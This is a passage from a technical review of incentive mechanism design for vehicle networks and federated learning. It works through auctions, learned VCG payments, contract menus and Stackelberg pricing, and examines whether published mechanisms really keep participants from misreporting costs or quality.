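$$(b - c)\,q(b) - \int_c^b q(z)\,dz.$$

Under a monotone rule, $q(z)$ is at least $q(b)$ everywhere between $c$ and $b$, so this change is never positive. The same reasoning rules out a gain from bidding below cost. If a network's choices are monotone and the platform makes critical payments, vehicles therefore have no reason to lie about their costs, even when the network misses the best set of winners and so reduces welfare.

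Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Automated Auction Framework for Wireless Federated Learning Services Market*, used this approach for federated learning. Each data owner states a price, the amount of data it holds, how far its mix of categories differs from the whole population's, and the radio channels it needs. Two owners that need the same channel can't both win. The monotonicity condition requires a winner to still win if it lowers its price or offers more data. They designed one auction with a hand-written selection rule and another that uses deep reinforcement learning and a network whose input is a graph of the channel conflicts. They report proofs that both auctions are truthful, and they report significantly higher social welfare from the learned one.

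These proofs don't cover exaggerated quality. Jiao and colleagues assume that no owner claims to have more data, or a more representative mix, than it does, and they class such claims as attacks on the model. This assumption rules out the lie that benefited vehicle A in the earlier quality example.

In the hand-written auction, an owner can gain by claiming that its data are worse than they are. The platform groups owners by how unrepresentative, or skewed, their data are, then handles the groups in random order. Suppose two owners in the same group need the same channel and hold the same amount of data. The more expensive one loses if it is honest. If it overstates its skew enough to land in an otherwise empty group, the platform reaches that group before its rival's half the time. When that happens, the owner wins and, with no rival in its group, is paid the highest price at which hiring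 it would still be worthwhile. The random order thus gives the more expensive owner a chance to win by lying, although Jiao and colleagues argue that it removes any incentive to misstate skew.

### A network that sets the payments

Dütting, Feng and colleagues went further in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2019) and trained networks to produce both the winners and the payments. For their most general design, neither the VCG proof nor Myerson's applies. Instead, training penalises the network for any deviation gain it leaves open. For a platform that buys from vehicles, the quantity to minimise would be

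$$\text{payments} - \text{value of the work} + \sum_i \lambda_i g_i + \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i g_i^2,$$

where $g_i$ is vehicle $i$'s average deviation gain over a sample of cost combinations, and $\lambda_i$ and $\rho$ set the weight of the penalty.

Each training step begins with a new sample. For every vehicle in it, the program searches for the most profitable lie by nudging the stated cost in whichever direction raises the vehicle's profit. It then adjusts the network to reduce the total above. If vehicles can still gain by lying, it raises $\lambda_i$ so that later steps put more weight on honesty. According to Jiao and colleagues, this approach recovered all the known solutions to classical auctions of several items and found new designs for cases without a known solution.

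A low average deviation gain does not guarantee that no vehicle can profit by lying. Suppose a test covers 10,000 combinations of costs and finds a gain of 2 cents in ten of them and none in the rest, for an average of 0.002 cents. If one of those ten combinations is a cost of 2 cents for A and 4 cents for B, and the two park on the same street every morning, A can gain 2 cents every day by lying. The search may also miss the best lie, so the gain it finds is a lower bound. And the sample is drawn from the costs that the designers expected, while a real vehicle can submit any bid the platform accepts.

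Other designs are truthful by construction, whatever the network has learned. In a simple version, the network gives each vehicle a bonus based on public facts, such as its location. The platform subtracts the bonus from the vehicle's bid and picks the vehicle with the lowest result. Suppose the job would cost A 2 cents and B 4 cents. A gets no bonus, and B gets 3 cents because it is on a street that lacks footage. If both bid their true costs, A scores 2 and B scores 4 − 3 = 1, so B wins. The platform pays B 2 + 3 = 5 cents, the highest bid with which it would still have won. To beat B, A would have to bid below 1 cent, and it would then receive 1 cent for work that costs it 2. A badly trained network may set poor bonuses, but a vehicle can't change its own bonus by lying about its cost.

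Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023) extended this idea to auctions of several items in *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design*. Their network generates a list of possible outcomes, with bonuses and weights, without using the bids, and the auction then searches the list exactly. This is the safe kind of shortcut that Nisan and Ronen identified. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) offers each bidder a menu of items and prices that depends only on the other bidders' bids. Each bidder gets the entry that is best for it by its own bid, so lying cannot get it a better one. Two bidders could pick the same item, so GemNet adjusts prices after training to prevent this. Both designs are for sellers with several buyers, and their guarantees cover only private values, so they don't extend to a vehicle that exaggerates the quality of its footage.

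In *Ai-enhanced incentive design for crowdsourcing in internet of vehicles*, Yue, Sun and colleagues (2019) proposed a reverse auction for vehicles based on deep learning. They aimed to maximize revenue while making honesty each bidder's best choice whatever the others bid, and they evaluated the design in simulations.

### Reinforcement learning with VCG payments

Which vehicles are chosen in one round of federated learning affects what the shared model needs in the next. Tan and colleagues handle this with a fixed deduction from the scores of recently selected vehicles. *Sustainable Federated Learning with Long-term Online VCG Auction Mechanism* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a network that learns to balance the present round against later ones. *Long-Term Adaptive VCG Auction Mechanism for Sustainable Federated Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adapts the mechanism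 to a set of clients that changes periodically, as the set of cars in a district does. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Cooperation & Competition* (2024), details the core mechanism for a fixed set of clients.

The clients are devices that train the shared model, and each round is one step for the learning algorithm:

- **State:** every client's bid for one pass of training over its own data.
- **Action:** the number of passes the server assigns to each client. Zero leaves the client out.
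- **Reward:** the improvement in the model's accuracy on the server's own test data, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, minus the clients' costs.

The costs cover the energy for training and communication, plus a charge for using the data. This charge rises when the server has recently requested more passes than usual from a client, and falls when it has requested fewer.

The server learns its policy by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of deep reinforcement learning. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, because one large step based on noisy results can ruin it. In the tests, each run of the auction lasted five rounds, and the policy stabilised after about 2,000 practice runs. Wu set $\lambda$ to 1,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 improved accuracy at a modest extra cost, whereas values above 5,000 mostly added cost.

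Payment to client $i$ follows the VCG formula, with welfare summed over all of training instead of a single round. It equals everyone else's welfare under $\tau^*$, the best policy with all clients, minus the most welfare the system could reach without client $i$. The server records contributions during training and settles the payments at the end.

The server must train an additional network for each client to find the second term. Wu shortened this training by copying the first two layers of the main network into each additional network, adding a little random noise, and training from there. The table compares this shortcut with training each network from scratch.

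| Images used | Welfare, trained from scratch | Welfare, copied layers | Training time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 602.94 | 592.94 | 55% |
| Clothing | 560.70 | 551.40 | 55% |
| Small photographs | 48.64 | 43.07 | 50% |

Wu's proof that clients will be honest is the VCG proof with long-term welfare in place of single-round welfare. It assumes that the policy $\tau^*$ maximises welfare. PPO does not guarantee finding the best policy, so the proof doesn't apply to the trained network. Like the flawed network that turned away A, the trained network could let a client profit by lying, or pay an honest client less than its cost.

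The copied layers also leave a gap in the VCG proof, which requires the second term to be independent of client $i$'s bids. The main network learned from those bids before the server copied its layers. This would not matter if each copy found the exact optimum, but the welfare losses in the table suggest that the copies fall short. The formula overpays a client by the full amount of any shortfall in the second term.

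The reward is also hard to compute outside a simulation because it subtracts the clients' true costs, which the auction is supposed to reveal. A real server would have to subtract the stated costs instead, so clients' false reports would affect the training signal.

Wu compared the mechanism with three others. "Myopia" searches exhaustively for the best choice in each round separately and pays by the VCG formula. In "Expert-FedAvg", an experienced person sets the number of passes by hand. "Greedy" repeats the best strategy found so far 80% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. On handwritten digits, the learned auction produced 36% more long-term welfare than Myopia. It paid clients 37% less than Myopia on digits, 39% less on clothing and 60% less on photographs. Since Myopia finds the exact optimum for each round, the welfare gain comes from planning ahead.

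Each simulated bid in the experiments was the client's true cost plus zero-mean random noise. Wu presents the noise as strategic behaviour, but it puts bids below the true cost as often as above it and ignores what the client would earn, so the experiments did not let clients lie for profit. In the payment comparison, Wu raised payments under Expert-FedAvg and Greedy by up to 60% above cost to represent dishonest clients, but applied no mark-up to the learned auction and Myopia, on the ground that both are truthful. The lower payments therefore depend on the honesty that the proof was meant to establish. In a check on individual rationality, total payments exceeded total costs on all three datasets, but this doesn't show that each client's payment covered its own cost.

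A direct test would train one client to bid for its own profit while the others bid honestly. If the set of clients changes, the test would need repeating for different sets, because the best policy and the VCG payments depend on the set.

### Service providers that bid in a borrowed currency

*An Enhanced Dual-Currency VCG Auction Mechanism for Resource Allocation in IoV* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets its bidders learn to lie. The bidders are companies that provide vehicles with services such as navigation and driver assistance. They compete for shares of a network operator's bandwidth, computing power and storage. The operator wants to maximise the total benefit of these services but doesn't know how much each company would benefit from a given share. A company may also be unable to express this benefit as a formula.

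Each company bids in a virtual currency borrowed from a "bank" and later pays a tax in real money. The bank estimates the total benefit of the best allocation and lends out that amount in proportion to the bids. The tax is the usual VCG charge for the harm a company's presence does to the others, plus a penalty on the gap between its loan and the operator's estimate of the company's benefit.

Suppose the estimates are 60 for company 1 and 40 for company 2. If they bid 60 and 40, the bank lends them those amounts and neither pays a penalty. If company 1 bids 90 instead, it receives 100 × 90/130, or about 69, and pays a penalty on the extra 9. When the bids add up to more than the estimated maximum benefit, the operator also adds random noise to the allocation, which makes exaggeration less useful.

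The formulas in Wang and colleagues' paper make honest bidding an equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each company if the others are honest. The paper calls it a dominant strategy, which would make it best whatever the others do, but it can fail to be best when another company underbids. Suppose company 2 bids 20 instead of 40. If company 1 honestly bids 60, its loan is 100 × 60/80 = 75, and it pays a penalty on a gap of 15. If it bids 30, its loan is 60 and it pays no penalty. The bids add up to less than 100 either way, so the operator adds no noise, and in the model the allocation is the same. Company 1 therefore does better by halving its bid too.

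The proof also assumes infinitely many rounds, after which the estimates are unbiased and don't depend on the bids. But the learning algorithm's reward is the sum of the bids. The bank also relies on data about each company's profits and its users' satisfaction, so a company that could falsify this data would have another way to change its tax.

The learning method is designed for many bidders. The operator trains one network for each company, and each network adjusts that company's share by up to 30% per round. The network takes in the average of the other companies' shares and adjustments, a simplification known as a mean field, instead of tracking each company separately. The bank estimates what the others would achieve without company 1 by setting that company's share to zero in the existing networks, whereas Wu's server trains a new set of networks for each absent bidder.

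In the simulations, every company had its own learning algorithm that chose bids to maximise its profit. In a test with five companies, Wang and colleagues made one overbid from round 400 and underbid from round 650. Its profit never exceeded what it had earned with honest bids, although its false bids changed the others' profits. In another test, two of the five shared an algorithm that maximised their combined profit, and they still settled on honest bids. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty on loans, the pair found bids that raised their joint profit and reduced total welfare.

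This is better evidence than a test with noisy but honest bids, because the bidders were looking for profitable lies. Such lies may still exist, since the learning algorithm may have missed them and the tests covered only five companies, with benefits of one mathematical form. The method is also slow for a road network, taking 36,600 seconds for 500 rounds with 50 companies, or about 73 seconds a round. A rival VCG design that divides resources into small units took 1.14 million seconds at its finer setting.

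### A learned choice between two vehicle markets

*Decentralized Multimedia Data Sharing in IoV* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a car that wants a film or a map file can buy pieces of it from nearby cars instead of waiting for a roadside unit to send them. Each roadside unit runs two local markets. The urgent market matches a buyer with a seller immediately through a second-price auction. The other collects bids from buyers and sellers and clears them periodically using Preston McAfee's double auction.

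McAfee's auction ranks buyers from the highest bid down and sellers from the lowest asking price up. Suppose four buyers bid 9, 7, 5 and 2 cents, and four sellers ask for 1, 3, 4 and 8. The first three pairs could trade profitably, but the fourth could not. The auctioneer averages the fourth pair's bid and asking price, (2 + 8)/2 = 5. None of the first three buyers bid less than this and none of the first three sellers asked for more, so all three pairs trade at 5 cents. If the fourth seller had asked for 12, the average would have been 7, too much for the buyer who bid 5. The auctioneer would then have dropped the third pair, charged the two remaining buyers that pair's bid of 5 cents each, and paid the two remaining sellers its asking price of 4. In both cases, vehicles that don't trade set the prices for those that do, so no trader can improve its own price by lying.

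A neural network for each buyer chooses which of the two markets to enter, based on the number of traders nearby, the last price and the connection speeds. The rules of both auctions stay the same. Fan and colleagues prove truthfulness assuming these entry choices are already fixed, so the proof for McAfee's auction still holds, but it does not cover whether a buyer would follow the network's choice. The networks learn from a reward that combines total welfare, the platform's deficit and transmission delays, so a selfish buyer might earn more in the other market.

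A more basic problem is that the urgent market's rules, as printed, select the seller with the highest asking price and pay it the highest price in the pool, which would reward sellers for asking more. This may be a slip in the notation, since a standard second-price auction among sellers picks the lowest price and pays the second-lowest. But the proof for this market discusses only buyers.

The simulation placed 20 to 80 vehicles and four roadside units in one square kilometre. The learned choice of market scored up to 10% higher on the combined reward than a random choice, and it reduced delays. However, using second-price auctions alone gave the highest welfare, and using double auctions alone left no deficit and gave the shortest delays, because fewer vehicles traded. None of the reported tests included a vehicle that submitted false bids, or a buyer that chose its market purely for its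 own profit.

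## Contracts: menus that sort vehicles, set by formula or learned

An auction needs several bidders, because the losing bids set the price. But a platform often deals with one vehicle at a time, such as the only car parked near a roadside unit. It can then publish a contract menu, a list of task and payment pairs, and let the vehicle pick one pair or decline them all. If the platform has chosen the pairs well, a vehicle with low costs picks a large task and a vehicle with high costs picks a small one, so the choice reveals the cost without the vehicle having to state it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2021) calls this the "self-revealing property" of contracts. The vehicle can't make a counter-offer, so the platform holds all the bargaining power, as *Sustainable Incentives for Mobile Crowdsensing* (2017) points out.

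### A menu for two types of vehicle

Suppose an hour of footage of quality $q$ is worth $q$ dollars to the platform and costs a vehicle $\theta q^2/2$ dollars to produce. Half the vehicles are efficient, with $\theta = 1$, and half are costly, with $\theta = 2$. The platform knows these odds but can't tell which kind a given vehicle is.

If the platform could tell which type each vehicle was, it would buy quality up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it was worth, which is $q = 1/\theta$. It would buy quality 1 from an efficient vehicle for 1/2 dollar and quality 1/2 from a costly one for 1/4 dollar. Each payment would just cover the vehicle's cost, and the platform would make 3/8 dollar per vehicle on average.

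Those two pairs don't work as a menu. An efficient vehicle makes no profit on its own item, but it can produce quality 1/2 for 1/8 dollar, so it takes the costly vehicle's item and keeps 1/8 dollar. The platform then makes only 1/4 dollar on every vehicle.

Let $(q_e, p_e)$ be the quality and payment meant for efficient vehicles and $(q_c, p_c)$ the pair meant for costly ones. The participation constraints ensure that neither type loses money:

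$$p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}q_e^2 \ge 0, \qquad p_c - q_c^2 \ge 0.$$

The truth-telling constraints ensure that neither type prefers the other's item:

$$p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}q_e^2 \ge p_c - \tfrac{1}{2}q_c^2, \qquad p_c - q_c^2 \ge p_e - q_e^2.$$

The platform wants to pay as little as these constraints allow. It can pay the costly vehicle exactly its cost, $p_c = q_c^2$. An efficient vehicle could do that job for half as much and keep $q_c^2/2$, so its own item must leave it at least the same profit. The lowest payment that does so is

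$$p_e = \tfrac{1}{2}q_e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}q_c^2.$$

The extra $q_c^2/2$ is the efficient vehicle's information rent. The remaining two constraints then hold as long as $q_e \ge q_c$. With these payments, the platform's expected profit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(q_e - \tfrac{1}{2}q_e^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}q_c^2\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(q_c - q_c^2\right).$$

The terms in $q_e$ are largest at $q_e = 1$. Those in $q_c$ add up to $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(q_c - \tfrac{3}{2}q_c^2\right)$, which is largest at $q_c = 1/3$. The best menu therefore offers 5/9 dollar for quality 1 and 1/9 dollar for quality 1/3.

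| Vehicle | Profit from quality 1 for 5/9 | Profit from quality 1/3 for 1/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| Costly | −4/9 | 0 |

The platform now makes 1/3 dollar per vehicle instead of 3/8. It buys only quality 1/3 from costly vehicles, even though quality up to 1/2 is worth producing, because buying higher quality from them would raise the rent it owes to efficient vehicles. If it bought quality 1/2 from them, the rent would rise from 1/18 to 1/8 dollar and its profit would fall to 5/16 dollar per vehicle.

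As the table shows, an efficient vehicle does equally well by taking the item meant for it or by posing as a costly vehicle and taking the smaller one. The theory assumes that it takes the item meant for it, but a cautious platform would pay slightly more than 5/9 for the larger item. If the platform pays 55 cents instead of 55.6, an efficient vehicle gains about half a cent by taking the smaller item, and the platform's profit on that vehicle falls from about 44 cents to 22. A tiny error in a payment can therefore be expensive, which matters when a neural network sets the payment.

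The method extends to any number of types. Number them from the costliest, $k = 1$, to the cheapest, $k = K$, and set $p_0 = q_0 = 0$. The platform pays

$$p_k = p_{k-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_k\left(q_k^2 - q_{k-1}^2\right),$$

which makes each type indifferent between its own item and the one below. With ten types there are 10 participation constraints and 90 truth-telling constraints. These ten equations satisfy all of them, provided that quality never falls from one type to the next cheaper one.

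### What the menu assumes

The platform needs to know how common each type is. If nine vehicles in ten were efficient, it would cut the quality of the costly vehicles' item to 1/11 to save on rent. Wrong odds reduce its profit but give no vehicle a reason to lie, because the odds don't appear in the constraints. Leaving a type off the list is more harmful. A vehicle with $\theta = 3$ would lose 1/18 dollar on the smaller item, so it would decline both items. Vehicles can also decline both if their costs change after the platform writes the menu.

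The types must also have a clear order, so that of any two vehicles, one can provide every increase in quality more cheaply than the other. If one car has a good camera and a slow radio, and another has the reverse, neither is cheaper for every increase, so the chain of payments above no longer rules out every lie.

The platform must be able to measure the quality of what it receives. If it can't distinguish quality 1 from quality 1/3, every vehicle will take the 5/9 dollar and send the cheapest clip it can. A menu therefore can't get vehicles to report honestly about ice that has since melted, unless audits provide the missing measurement.

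Finally, both sides must keep to the contract. The platform must pay after delivery and must not renegotiate once a vehicle's choice has revealed its cost.

### Hidden effort needs a different payment

A vehicle's type is set before it signs a contract, and a menu can sort vehicles by type. The vehicle chooses its effort after signing. Economists call the problem of hidden types adverse selection and the problem of hidden effort moral hazard.

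Suppose a usable clip is worth 10 cents. Cleaning the lens costs the driver 1 cent and raises the chance of a usable clip from 50% to 90%. Under a flat payment, the driver would again skip the cleaning. If the platform instead pays 10 cents for each usable clip and charges a fixed fee of 4 cents, cleaning raises the driver's expected payment by 4 cents, which is more than the 1 cent it costs.

*Sustainable Incentives for Mobile Crowdsensing* describes this as the best contract when effort is hidden and luck affects quality. The worker receives the full value of the result and pays a fixed "deductible". This suits workers who don't mind risk. A driver who cleans the lens and still gets a bad clip loses 5 cents, so the platform has to weaken the incentive and offer some insurance to drivers who dislike such losses.

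### Two contracts for federated learning

*Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) presents a contract in which a device's private type is the quality of its data. Each item on the menu pairs a processor speed with a reward. The platform knows from past observations how common each quality level is, and it has a total budget for rewards. The same chain of indifference as above fixes the payments, and standard optimisation software then finds the best speeds. The test had 100 data owners with images of handwritten digits, and the accuracy of their data ranged from 20% to 92%.

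Kang and colleagues assume that better data need fewer passes of local training, so quality affects the device's own energy use, unlike in the earlier auction example. Owners of good data can then run their processors fast using less energy than owners of poor data would, so they pick the menu items with high speeds.

The link breaks if a device with poor data stops training early. The contract lets the platform blacklist a device that misbehaves and withhold its payment, but only if the platform detects the misbehavior. The platform can't tell from an update's arrival time alone whether a device stopped early, because a slow processor that makes few passes can finish at the same moment as a fast one that makes many.

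Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, dealt with private data quality and hidden effort together. Each item has a registration fee $f$ and a reward $R$. A device pays the fee, trains the model and submits it, and the server tests the model on its own data. If the model reaches the accuracy that the item requires, the device receives the reward. Otherwise it gets nothing and loses the fee. Its expected profit is

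$$\theta e R - f - \tfrac{c}{2}e^2,$$

where $\theta$ now measures how well the device's data cover the range of possible cases, $e$ is its effort on a scale from 0 to 1, and $c$ sets the cost of effort. The chance of passing is $\theta e$. The device does best by choosing $e = \theta R/c$, so a larger reward brings more effort, although the server never observes effort. Devices with better data are more likely to pass, so they are willing to pay a higher fee for a larger reward, and this sorts them.

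Tian and colleagues used ten types in a test with handwritten digits. The last row of the table follows from multiplying their figures for $\theta$ and $e$.

| | Lowest type | Fifth type | Highest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images held | 1,000 | 3,500 | 16,000 |
| Data coverage, θ | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.835 |
| Best effort, e | 0.279 | 0.519 | 0.936 |
| Accuracy required | 23% | 31% | 41% |
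| Chance of passing | 22% | 42% | 78% |

An honest device of the lowest type therefore fails almost four times in five, and loses its fee and its effort. The contract is individually rational only on average, like the earlier auction rule that charges contractors when a task fails. The required accuracies are low because the server's test covers cases that may be missing from a device's own data. One model's accuracy was 93% on a device's own data but 46% on the server's.

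In the published solution, each type's reward equals the full value of its model, as in the deductible contract. This leaves out the trade-off that cut the costly vehicle's item from quality 1/2 to 1/3. Solving the same equations with the rent included lowers the reward for every type except the highest, with a reduction of about 10% for the lowest type. The published menu still gives devices no reason to pick the wrong item, but the server earns less than it could.

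### A vehicle contract that hides the platform's budget

Saputra, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Federated Learning-Based Economic Framework for Internet-of-Vehicles*, reversed the usual roles by having the vehicles offer contracts to the platform, whose private type is how much it can pay. In each round the platform selects vehicles in busy areas that have a good record of useful information. Those vehicles collect data and compete by proposing pairs of information quality and payment. The truth-telling constraints ensure that the platform gains most from the offers designed for its true budget.

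Saputra and colleagues tested the design on British data covering the main roads of 190 districts and 1.5 million accidents between 2000 and 2016. The shared model converged up to 57% faster than with earlier ways of choosing participants, and total welfare was up to 27.2 times as high. Some of the extra speed may come from the selection of vehicles, which happens before anyone offers a contract. The constraints also don't make vehicles report the quality of their information honestly. The platform reads that quality from an app on the vehicle, which Saputra and colleagues assume is accurate.

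### Menus written by a neural network

*Contract-Based Computing Resource Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning in Vehicular Fog Computing* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2020) combines contracts with DRL for vehicles that lend idle processors to an overloaded base station. DRL is appealing partly because a trained network can quickly produce a new menu whenever radio conditions, energy prices or the mix of vehicles change, without solving the problem again. It may also handle types that have no clear order.

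A learned menu is easier to check than a learned auction because it offers only a few choices, so a tester doesn't have to search for the best lie. For each type on its list, the platform can compare the profit from the intended item with the profit from every other item. The largest difference is the deviation gain. With 27 types, this takes 702 comparisons. The result is exact for the types on the list but doesn't cover any the platform has overlooked.

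#### Learning the tasks and calculating the payments

One way to enforce the constraints is to have the network set only the tasks and to calculate the payments by formula. *Diffusion-based Dynamic Contract for Federated AI Agent Construction in Mobile Metaverses* (Wen, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this for edge servers, often installed in roadside units, that train parts of an AI agent for a cloud platform. A server's private type is its willingness to take part, which determines how much it values a payment relative to the energy it spends.

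The contract covers two periods. A server might feign low willingness in the first to get better terms in the second, so the truth-telling constraint for the first period also counts the profit that a server can expect in the second. The learning problem has these parts:

- **State:** the number of servers, the possible types and their probabilities, energy costs and the condition of the links.
- **Action:** the number of training rounds for each type in each period.
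- **Reward:** the platform's profit over both periods, minus a penalty on large values in the network's raw output.

The network is a diffusion model, the kind many image generators use. Here it starts from random numbers and removes the noise in six steps, leaving a list of tasks. *Diffusion Models for Future Networks and Communications* (2025) describes the same process for contracts in general and mentions uses in vehicle networks. *Contract-Theoretic Semantic Abstraction for Covert Communication in LAENets* (2026) also trains a diffusion model offline to turn network conditions into contract items, and derives the payments by formula. In that paper, one contract doesn't affect the conditions for the next, so the model serves as a fast substitute for solving each case separately.

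The payment formula keeps servers honest only if more willing types are assigned larger tasks. Wen and colleagues' reward and action do not enforce this order. In the two-type example, suppose a network sets the required quality at 0.4 for efficient vehicles and 0.5 for costly ones. The formula then pays 20.5 cents for the efficient vehicles' item and 25 cents for the costly vehicles' item. A costly vehicle breaks even on its own item but makes 4.5 cents on the efficient one, so it misreports its type. Sorting the tasks before calculating the payments would prevent this.

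Wen and colleagues rely on their proofs and do not measure how much a server could gain by misreporting under the menus that the network produces. They state that any misreport leaves a server strictly worse off, but under their formulas each type is indifferent between its item and the one below.

Pruning, which switches off the less important half of the network's neurons, improved their algorithm's performance by up to 23%. That comparison doesn't show how close the menus come to the optimum. In their model, payments rise in proportion to training rounds, and each extra round improves quality by less than the one before. Standard optimisation software can solve such problems exactly, so the menus could be compared with the exact optimum.

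#### Penalising menus that invite lies

*Semantic Information Marketing in The Metaverse* (Lotfi, Niyato and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner set both tasks and payments. Its platform buys data from vehicles and phones to build a virtual copy of a place. Each device has three private traits: how well it extracts the relevant content from its sensor data, how fast it transmits and how often it sends updates. Each trait has three levels, which gives 27 types that can't be ranked in a single order from costly to cheap.

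The platform trains a separate learner for each device. In every round, a learner can raise, lower or keep the price of its item, and do the same with the amount of data required. Its inputs are all the current items, the other learners' last moves and two flags from each device. One flag shows whether the device would lose money on its item, and the other shows whether it would do better with a different item. The reward is a weighted sum of the platform's profit, the fall in participation violations and the fall in truth-telling violations.

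With equal weights, the total reward levelled off after about 350 practice episodes, and violations fell, though not to zero. The platform's calculated revenue also fell, as expected, because the early figures included profits that the platform would not have received once devices picked the items they preferred. When each learner could see only its own item and flags, truth-telling violations hardly fell, because the learner could not see the rest of the menu changing. Putting 98% of the weight on truth-telling brought the average below one violation in most of the later episodes.

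The reward's two violation terms respond only to changes in the number of violations, so they are zero once that number stops changing, whether the menu has settled at no violations or at five. The count also treats a gain of half a cent like a gain of 50 cents.

Lotfi and colleagues come close to measuring deviation gain directly. They plot the devices' average profit from the items meant for them alongside their average profit from the items most profitable for them. The gap between the two curves is the average deviation gain, but the largest gain for any one type could be much higher.

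Outside a simulation, the flags come from the devices themselves, so a device could keep reporting that it would lose money until the learner raised its price. Lotfi and colleagues answer that a device can't predict how the menu will change or whether the current round is the last, so by lying it risks ending up with worse terms. As in Tan and colleagues' auction, this uncertainty makes lying riskier but doesn't make honesty the best choice.

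#### A deep Q-network for electric vehicles

In *Reinforcement Contract Design for Vehicular-Edge Computing Scheduling and Energy Trading*, Wang, Hou and colleagues designed contracts under which electric vehicles process data for a charging station while they charge. Each station has its own learner, which observes the battery level, computing resources and category of nearby vehicles, and the kind and size of the current task. The learner first chooses which vehicles to approach, then sets each vehicle's payment, charging power and share of the task. A deep Q-network estimates the long-run reward of each option, and the learner chooses the option with the highest estimate. The reward is the combined payoff of stations and vehicles.

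Wang and colleagues handle participation through a penalty in the reward. For truth-telling, they rely on the probability that a vehicle accepts the contract, which depends on the payment and on a "social distance" between the vehicle and the task. But a vehicle can accept a contract meant for another type. As printed, the formula even makes acceptance less likely when the payment rises. The private type is again the buyer's, since it describes how much computing the station needs.

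The table compares the learned contracts with a simple rule that approaches the nearest vehicles and with an exact solver for a version of the problem without uncertainty.

| Simulated network | Learned contracts, share of solver's welfare | Nearest-vehicle rule, share of solver's welfare | Vehicles' total payoff, learned (dollars) | Vehicles' total payoff, solver (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
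| 3 stations, 30 vehicles | 92.3% | 32.7% | −910 | −888 |
| 5 stations, 50 vehicles | 93.2% | 62.0% | −799 | −743 |
| 10 stations, 100 vehicles | 94.1% | 60.7% | −548 | −469 |

The learned contracts reach 92% to 94% of the solver's welfare, but the vehicles' total payoff is negative in every case, including the solver's, although the stated constraints require each vehicle's payoff to be at least zero. Wang and colleagues explain that the payments don't fully cover the cost of charging, but that vehicles still pay less than they would for charging alone. Taking part may therefore be worthwhile for a driver who has to charge anyway, but to reflect this, the participation constraint would have to compare the contract with ordinary charging instead of with zero. No station or vehicle misreports anything in the experiments, so the welfare figures measure how well the learners schedule tasks and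 charging when everyone is honest.

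## Stackelberg pricing, solved by formula or learned by trial

A contract menu needs a separate task and payment for every type of vehicle. A platform can instead announce a single price per unit of quality and let each vehicle decide how much to deliver. Economists treat this as a Stackelberg game. The leader, usually the platform, commits to a price. The followers, the vehicles, see the price and choose whatever response earns them most.

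The platform's commitment to a price matters because a vehicle bears its costs before it gets paid. If the platform could change the price after delivery, it would cut the price to zero, and a vehicle that foresaw this would deliver nothing. Publishing the tariff or having a third party hold the money makes the commitment believable.

### Working backwards from the vehicle's reply

Suppose that it costs a vehicle $cq^2/2$ cents to produce footage of quality $q$, and the platform pays $p$ cents per unit of quality. The vehicle's profit is

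$$pq - \tfrac{c}{2}q^2.$$

The vehicle raises its quality $q$ until the marginal cost $cq$ equals the price $p$, which gives $q = p/c$. Quality therefore rises with the price and falls with the cost parameter $c$.

Suppose also that quality $q$ is worth $4\sqrt{q}$ cents to the platform, so each further improvement is worth less than the one before. The platform first works out how the vehicle would reply to every possible price, and then picks the price whose reply suits it best. This method is called backward induction, because it solves the last move first. Putting $p/c$ in place of $q$ gives the platform's payoff:

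$$4\sqrt{\frac{p}{c}} - \frac{p^2}{c}.$$

The payoff is highest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{pc}} = \frac{2p}{c}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p^* = \sqrt[3]{c}.$$

The price $\sqrt[3]{c}$ and the reply $p^*/c$ form the Stackelberg equilibrium. The reply is the vehicle's best response to that price, and the platform can't gain by setting a different price, given how the vehicle would respond.

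The best price is therefore 1 cent for a vehicle with $c = 1$ and 2 cents for one with $c = 8$. The table also shows what happens if the platform mistakes one type of vehicle for the other.

| True cost, c | Price | Quality delivered | Platform's payoff | Vehicle's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (best) | 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.66 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 2 (best) | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.29 | 0.06 |

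If the platform mistakes the cheap vehicle for the expensive one, it loses almost half its payoff. It can't avoid the mistake simply by asking vehicles for their costs, because the formula uses those costs but gives vehicles no reason to report them honestly. A vehicle with a cost of 1 that claims a cost of 8 doubles the price and raises its profit from 0.50 to 2 cents. If it claims 27, the price rises to 3, and the platform pays 9 cents for footage worth 6.93.

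A single price also earns the platform less than an offer tailored to the vehicle would. If the platform knew that $c = 1$, it could offer the vehicle one item, quality 1.59 for 1.26 cents, and make 3.78 cents instead of 3. But a single price has the advantage that every vehicle in this example finds some quality worth supplying, as long as the price is positive. With a menu, a vehicle whose type is missing from the menu may decline every item, as the vehicle with $\theta = 3$ did earlier.

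### The price buys only what the platform can measure

So far the platform has paid for the quality it received. Suppose it can't measure quality and pays for the quality the vehicle claims, $\hat q$. The vehicle's profit becomes

$$p\hat q - \tfrac{c}{2}q^2.$$

The vehicle is paid for the quality it claims, and delivering real quality only adds to its cost, so its best reply is to deliver nothing and claim the highest quality the scale allows. If the scale stops at 1 and the price is 1 cent, the vehicle with $c = 1$ now makes 1 cent instead of 0.50, and the platform gets nothing in return. A platform that anticipates this reply will set a price of zero, and the market closes.

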